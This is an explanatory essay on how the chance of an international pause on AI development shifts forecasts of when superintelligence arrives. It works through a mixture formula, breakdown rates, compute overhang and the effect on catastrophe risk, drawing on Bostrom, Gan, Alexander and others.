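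Bostrom argues that the best time to pause is after AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely. Researchers could test the real system and use it to help with the research, so safety might improve very quickly for a few weeks or months, and then fairly quickly for another year or so. In many of his scenarios, the best pause at that point lasts a few months to a few years. An earlier pause would use up time when researchers had only weaker systems to study.

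The result depends heavily on counting only people already alive. Bostrom's earlier work found that very long delays could be worthwhile for the sake of future generations if they made extinction less likely. A longer wait would also be easier to justify if medicine improved without superintelligence.

Even among people alive today, the old and the sick have more to gain from an early launch than the young and healthy. Trump is 80 and Xi is 73, so the leaders who would decide whether to extend a pause may personally gain more from ending it than most of their citizens would, though they may not see it that way.

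Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could push AI work into the military. A temporary pause could also become a permanent ban, which is a reason to set the kind of expiry date Finke proposes, even though an expiry date makes a pause more fragile.

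A late pause would also be the hardest to enforce, because a cheater that already had AGI might need only weeks to gain a decisive lead. Governments that wanted to pause at that point would need to have trained inspectors, working monitoring equipment and the necessary laws in place before anyone reached it.

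## How does a pause that may fail change the distribution of arrival dates?

Allowing for a pause that may fail moves the later dates in a forecast much more than the early ones. In the example below, a 40% chance of a pause moves the median arrival of superintelligence from three years away to just under five. The date by which arrival is 75% likely moves from six years away to ten. If the forecaster assumed that any pause would last forever, the probability of arrival would never reach 75%.

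The calculation averages two forecasts. Let *F*₀(*t*) be the chance that superintelligence arrives within *t* years if there is no pause, *F*₁(*t*) the same chance if there is one, and *q* the probability of a pause. Then

*P*(arrival by *t*) = (1 − *q*) × *F*₀(*t*) + *q* × *F*₁(*t*)

The years count from the date when the pause either takes hold or doesn't.

### A worked example

Once a pause is in force, superintelligence can arrive if a covert project succeeds, or if the agreement breaks down and somebody wins the race that follows. Otherwise, the agreement holds and superintelligence doesn't arrive.

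Suppose that each event below has a constant rate. The agreement breaks down at 6.5% a year, the rate implied by the Plan A team's ten-year estimate, and covert projects succeed at 2.2% a year, based on one Plan A author's estimate of 20% over ten years. Without a pause, the median arrival is three years away, a rate of 23.1% a year. After a breakdown, the median arrival is 1.5 years away, a rate of 46.2% a year, because chips have built up during the pause. Both medians are invented, and the whole example is an illustration, not a forecast.

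Writing *b* for the breakdown rate, *c* for the covert rate and *r* for the rate of arrival after a breakdown, the chance that superintelligence has still not arrived after *t* years is

1 − *F*₁(*t*) = *e*^(−(*b*+*c*)*t*) + [*b*/(*r* − *b* − *c*)] × [*e*^(−(*b*+*c*)*t*) − *e*^(−*rt*)]

The first term is the chance that the agreement is still holding. The second is the chance that it has broken down but nobody has won the race yet, added up over every date on which it could have broken down. After ten years, this comes to

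0.419 + 0.173 × (0.419 − 0.010) = 0.490

so *F*₁(10) is 51%. The table shows how the possible outcomes divide.

| Situation ten years after the pause begins | Chance |
|---|---|
| The agreement is holding and superintelligence has not arrived | 42% |
| The agreement has broken down and the race is still on | 7% |
| Superintelligence arrived after a breakdown | 36% |
| Superintelligence arrived from a covert project | 15% |

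The chance of arrival within ten years is 90% without a pause and 51% with one. If a pause has a 40% chance of happening, the overall chance is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 51%, or about 74%.

| | No pause | Pause certain | 40% chance of a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival within 5 years | 69% | 26% | 51% |
| Arrival within 10 years | 90% | 51% | 74% |
| Arrival within 20 years | 99% | 79% | 91% |
| 25% likely by year | 1.2 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
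| 50% likely by year | 3.0 | 9.8 | 4.8 |
| 75% likely by year | 6.0 | 17.8 | 10.2 |

The early dates barely move because there is a 60% chance that no pause begins, and in most of those cases superintelligence comes soon. The later dates move more because they depend on the cases where a pause holds.

Treating the pause as permanent would give a 54% chance (0.6 × 90%) of arrival within ten years and a median of 7.8 years. Ignoring the pause would give a 90% chance and a median of three years. In this example, both shortcuts are wrong by similar amounts.

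Some of the inputs probably make the pause look too weak. The 6.5% includes impairment, and the example treats every impairment as a return to full-speed racing. The 2.2% includes covert projects that are only on course to overtake the open ones. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* contains a lower estimate from the plan's team, about a 10% chance that a covert project reaches top-expert AI undetected before 2040. Over ten years, that is about 1.1% a year. Replacing the 2.2% with this figure would lower the chance of arrival within ten years from 51% to 45% if a pause were certain, but only from 74% to 72% overall.

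### How much does the breakdown rate matter?

The next table varies only the breakdown rate. The 2.5% rate matches the historical base rate for all nine past agreements, and the 4% rate matches the one for the three treaties between Washington and Moscow.

| Yearly breakdown rate | Arrival within 10 years if a pause is certain | Median if a pause is certain | Arrival within 10 years with a 40% chance of a pause | Median with a 40% chance of a pause |
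|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 31.5 years | 62% | 6.0 years |
| 2.5% | 34% | 16.0 years | 68% | 5.4 years |
| 4% | 41% | 12.7 years | 70% | 5.1 years |
| 6.5% | 51% | 9.8 years | 74% | 4.8 years |
| 13% | 69% | 6.6 years | 82% | 4.2 years |

The breakdown rate matters a great deal once a pause exists. Before then, it hardly affects the median, but it still matters for the ten-year figure. Raising the rate from 2.5% to 13% changes that figure about as much as lowering the chance of a pause from 60% to 20%. Forecasters interested in the next five years should therefore spend more effort on whether a pause will begin, while those interested in the 2040s should also study how likely it is to break down.

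Letting the breakdown risk fall over time makes less difference. In the earlier falling-risk version, the risk is about 9.4% a year for five years and 3.7% afterwards. If a pause is certain to happen, this makes the chance of arrival 54% instead of 51% within ten years of the pause, and 75% instead of 79% within twenty years.

### Why might AI develop faster after a pause?

The example assumes that, because of a compute overhang, a race after a pause breaks down takes half as long as one without a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) calculates how large this effect could be for a single AI developer that stops and then resumes. Like Gan's model of agreements, the calculation assumes that full-speed development from Automated Coder to expert-beating AI takes 18 months and that research capacity doubles every year.

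A developer that pauses at the start for *d* years misses some research, but it then resumes with more computing power than it had. If a milestone would have arrived after *T*₀ years without the pause, it arrives after

*T* = log₂(2^*T*₀ + 2^*d* − 1)

The term 2^*d* − 1 is the research capacity that the developer lost to the pause and has to make up. For a one-year pause, 2^1.5 + 2 − 1 is about 3.83, so development finishes after 1.94 years instead of 1.5, which delays the final milestone by only about five months.

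| Length of pause | Development time after it ends | Delay to the final milestone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | None |
| 6 months | 14.4 months | 2.4 months |
| 1 year | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 2 years | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 5 years | 1 month | 43 months |

An overhang can cancel most of the delay from a short pause but only a small part of the delay from a long one. The developer can't save more than the 18 months it would have needed without a pause, so a five-year pause delays the final milestone by at least three and a half years. These results also assume that computing power keeps doubling every six months throughout the pause. If governments froze the chip supply and algorithms didn't improve either, a one-year pause would cause a one-year delay.

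The overhang argument featured prominently in a 2023 online debate about pausing AI, which Scott Alexander summarised in *Pause For Thought*. The Future of Life Institute had recently published an open letter asking companies to stop their largest training runs for six months. Opponents replied that such a pause might slow algorithmic research slightly but wouldn't stop chips from improving. When it ended, they argued, every company would rush to use the better hardware, and AI would make one large jump instead of several small ones that researchers could study. Alexander reported that nobody in the debate would defend the six-month version, and that many of them thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big models anyway.

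Two participants worried about how a longer pause would end. Nora Belrose argued that as other countries caught up, politicians would come under pressure to lift the restrictions quickly, so the restart would not be gradual. Matthew Barnett thought that an indefinite pause would either collapse, releasing the whole overhang at once, or need more and more international coercion to sustain it. Some supporters of a pause reply that these are descriptions of a failed pause, and that a successful one would end only when it was safe. That is a fair reply about what governments should aim for, but forecasters also have to account for pauses that fail.

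Alexander concluded that most participants expected any pause to be temporary. He used an online forecasting tool that predicted the singularity (runaway technological change driven by AI) for 2040. When he severely limited everyone's computing power in the tool, the latest date he could get was 2070.

According to Gan, Plan A warns that an overhang of unused computing power could lead to a very fast takeoff when an international agreement ends. One co-author wrote that this could easily leave the world in more danger than if it had never slowed down. The plan still calls for more chips, partly because they would let companies use less efficient methods that are easier to check, such as models that write out their reasoning in plain language. As a safeguard, it proposes destroying the added chips if the deal breaks down.

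Forethought points out that the number of possible racers also grows in Plan A, as more companies and countries acquire enough chips and good enough software to start a dangerously fast intelligence explosion. The breakdown rate in the example is constant, but more possible racers could raise it, and would also mean that more projects raced after a breakdown.

Freezing chips alone doesn't remove the problem, because software could still advance and leave developers with better algorithms at the restart. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* divides the possible overhang into investment, hardware and software, and notes that developers can use up one of these only by increasing the others. Forethought still prefers to start with a chip freeze because it keeps more options open. Governments could build data centres later if they found they needed more computing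 power, but persuading people to destroy valuable existing ones would be very hard.

A restart may be slower than the overhang argument suggests. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that companies may not scale up all at once, because investors would rather fund a tenfold increase and see the results than fund a thousandfold increase immediately. Larger projects also take longer to plan and build. This is a good objection if a pause has left companies with unspent money or better chip designs, but it is much weaker against Plan A, where the chips would already be installed and running.

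For the arrival date, the size of the overhang turns out to matter less than one might expect:

| Median time from breakdown to superintelligence | Arrival within 10 years if a pause is certain | Median if a pause is certain | Arrival within 10 years with a 40% chance of a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 58% | 8.0 years | 77% |
| 1.5 years (the example) | 51% | 9.8 years | 74% |
| 3 years (no overhang) | 44% | 11.6 years | 72% |
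| 10 years (chip industry dismantled) | 28% | 17.9 years | 65% |

Even if superintelligence followed a breakdown immediately, the overall chance of arrival within ten years would rise by only three percentage points. Most of the delay comes from waiting for the agreement to fail, and an overhang doesn't shorten that wait unless it makes the agreement less stable. The last row is rough, because a constant rate allows some very quick arrivals that would be impossible if companies had to rebuild chip factories first. The main worry about an overhang is that AI would develop too quickly for anyone to correct mistakes, which is hard to judge from the arrival date.

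### What if the pause has a planned end?

In the worked example, governments never end the pause on purpose, but Plan A expects them to end it in 2040. A scheduled restart makes superintelligence more likely to arrive soon after that date. If a pause is certain, ending every agreement still in force after ten years raises the chance that superintelligence arrives in years ten to twelve from 8% to 30%, assuming development then takes a median of 1.5 more years.

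A scheduled restart hardly changes the early part of the forecast, but it removes most of the long tail. With a 40% chance of a pause, superintelligence is 90% likely by year 12.4 with a scheduled restart and by year 18.7 without one. The distribution with a scheduled restart has two humps, one in the next few years from futures with no pause and one just after the restart, so a single median describes it badly.

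However, a forecaster shouldn't put all of the second hump in 2040. Astral Codex Ten says the scenario moves to superintelligence soon after that date mainly to keep the story going. By then, governments would have given well-aligned AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons, so that nobody could use these weapons to break the deal. Alexander thinks people should wait until 2100 if those AIs advise it. The breakdown rate would presumably be much lower after such a handover, so the constant 6.5% would no longer apply.

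It seems better to spread the restart over several years and leave some chance of an extension. If half the surviving agreements continued past year ten, the jump in the forecast would be about half as large.

### How does a slowdown differ from a halt?

If there is no overhang, a halt moves every date in the no-pause forecast later by the same amount. A slowdown stretches the forecast, so if AI developed at half speed, *F*₁(*t*) would equal *F*₀(*t*/2) and every date would be twice as far away.

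| | 25% likely by year | 50% likely by year | 75% likely by year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 1.2 | 3 | 6 |
| Three-year halt | 4.2 | 6 | 9 |
| Permanent half-speed slowdown | 2.5 | 6 | 12 |

The halt and the slowdown have the same median arrival date here, but the slowdown does less to prevent an early arrival and more to delay a late one.

A limit on computing power could produce this kind of stretching. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, study the length of software task that AI agents can complete with 50% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found that this "time horizon" doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Computing power was also growing exponentially. Whitfill and colleagues argue that the two growth rates are proportional:

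growth rate of time horizon = *k* × growth rate of computing power

The constant *k* combines two effects. More computing power lets researchers do larger training runs and more of the experiments that lead to better algorithms. In this model, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of the time horizon.

A slowdown then delays longer tasks more. Going from tasks that take one working day to tasks that take a working month (21 days) requires about 4.4 doublings, which take 31 months at seven months each and 62 months at half speed. Reaching tasks that take a working year requires about eight doublings, so halving the speed adds 56 months instead of 31. Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. The forecast date for one-month tasks at 50% reliability moved from 2029 to 2033, and at 80% reliability the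 delay was seven years.

The evidence for the proportional relationship is fairly thin. In two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the time horizon rose with training compute roughly as predicted, although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. More importantly, the forecast depends on the assumption that computing power is the only real constraint on algorithmic research. That assumption rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, which is one of the main things a pause is meant to prevent. If such an explosion is possible, slower growth in computing power could lengthen the early part of the forecast but then stop delaying progress.

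Plan A would also cap AI capability, prohibiting superintelligence until the governments lift the cap. A forecaster could therefore use the stretched curve for earlier milestones, such as AI that does most office work, and the mixture formula for superintelligence.

### Are pauses more likely when AI comes late?

The simple formula uses the same probability of a pause however fast AI would otherwise develop, but Alexander's view in Astral Codex Ten is that a pause is more likely if AI comes late.

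A pause delays AI less overall if it mostly happens in futures where AI was going to arrive late anyway. Suppose that AI develops quickly in half of all possible futures, with a median arrival time of 1.5 years without a pause, and slowly in the other half, with a median of six years. If the chance of a pause were 40% in both halves, and a pause worked as it does in the example, the overall median would be 4.9 years. If the chance were instead 20% in the fast futures and 60% in the slow ones, it would still average 40%, but the overall median would fall to 4.1 years and the chance of arrival within ten years would rise from 71% to 74%.

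News that a pause had begun would then be evidence about the technology. With these figures, it would raise the probability of a slow future from 50% to 75%, so the forecaster should also expect a slower race if the pause broke down. However, a frightening accident could cause a pause in a fast future too.

The start date matters for a similar reason. The worked example assumes the pause starts immediately, but governments might need two years to negotiate and set it up. By then there is a 37% chance that superintelligence has already arrived. If there is a 40% chance of a pause in the remaining cases, the overall median falls from 4.8 years to 3.6, and the chance of arrival within ten years is 79%. Alexander's 40% includes pauses that begin much later, so using it in the formula as if every pause began today would overstate the delay.

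### Does a later arrival mean a lower risk?

Delaying superintelligence doesn't necessarily make it safer. Alexander puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, and he leaves it at about 20% even given a 40% chance of a pause. He says a pause might help alignment research a little but would mostly postpone the danger, and that a pause is more likely in futures that were already safer. The figure would fall to 12% only if a pause removed the danger completely.

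A simple calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that unrestrained development has a 20% risk of catastrophe. A pause that lasts ten years and ends as planned reduces this to 10%, while one that fails leaves a risk of 25%, because development is faster afterwards. (The 10% and 25% are invented.) At the example's rates, 42% of pauses last ten years, so the overall risk with a pause is

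0.42 × 10% + 0.58 × 25% = 19%

The pause delays the median arrival by almost seven years but lowers the risk by only about one percentage point. If the risk after a failed pause were above 27%, the pause would increase the overall risk.

How developers use a pause can matter much more than how long it lasts. In Gan's scenario, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Operating powerful models adds risk every month, and training stronger ones adds risk with every gain in capability. If safety research achieves nothing, a one-year pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe only to about 70%. This small reduction comes from the overhang, which shortens the time developers spend at the later, more dangerous levels of capability.

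That result assumes that a given gain in capability is equally dangerous however quickly it comes. If rapid gains are more dangerous, the overhang could increase the risk instead. A pause that begins more than about 13 months into the 18-month period leaves people living with a dangerous model for longer, and raises the risk if they learn nothing.

The result is very different if safety research is productive. Gan considers a developer that spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then resumes development at the original pace. Because its computing power has quadrupled, development at that pace takes an eighth of its chips instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 2%, or 8% if safety research is about 30% less productive than Gan assumes. Under this plan, however, customers get no service for two and a half years. Extra chips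 can therefore make planned development safer, even though they would make a race more dangerous. A company racing after a pause breaks down would have little reason to use them for safety.

How much an overhang matters also depends on how dangerous AI would be without a pause. Forethought notes that if an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster could add little risk. But if the risk were only 10%, perhaps because a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, building up chips during a pause could raise it a lot.

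A long pause also leaves people exposed to other dangers that advanced AI might have helped prevent. Alexander guesses that over thirty years, biological weapons, nuclear weapons and social decline would each have a 5% chance of destroying humanity, for a combined chance of about 14% if the risks are independent. He still thinks a thirty-year pause would probably be worthwhile, partly because it might not last that long, and he considers a five-year pause an easy choice.
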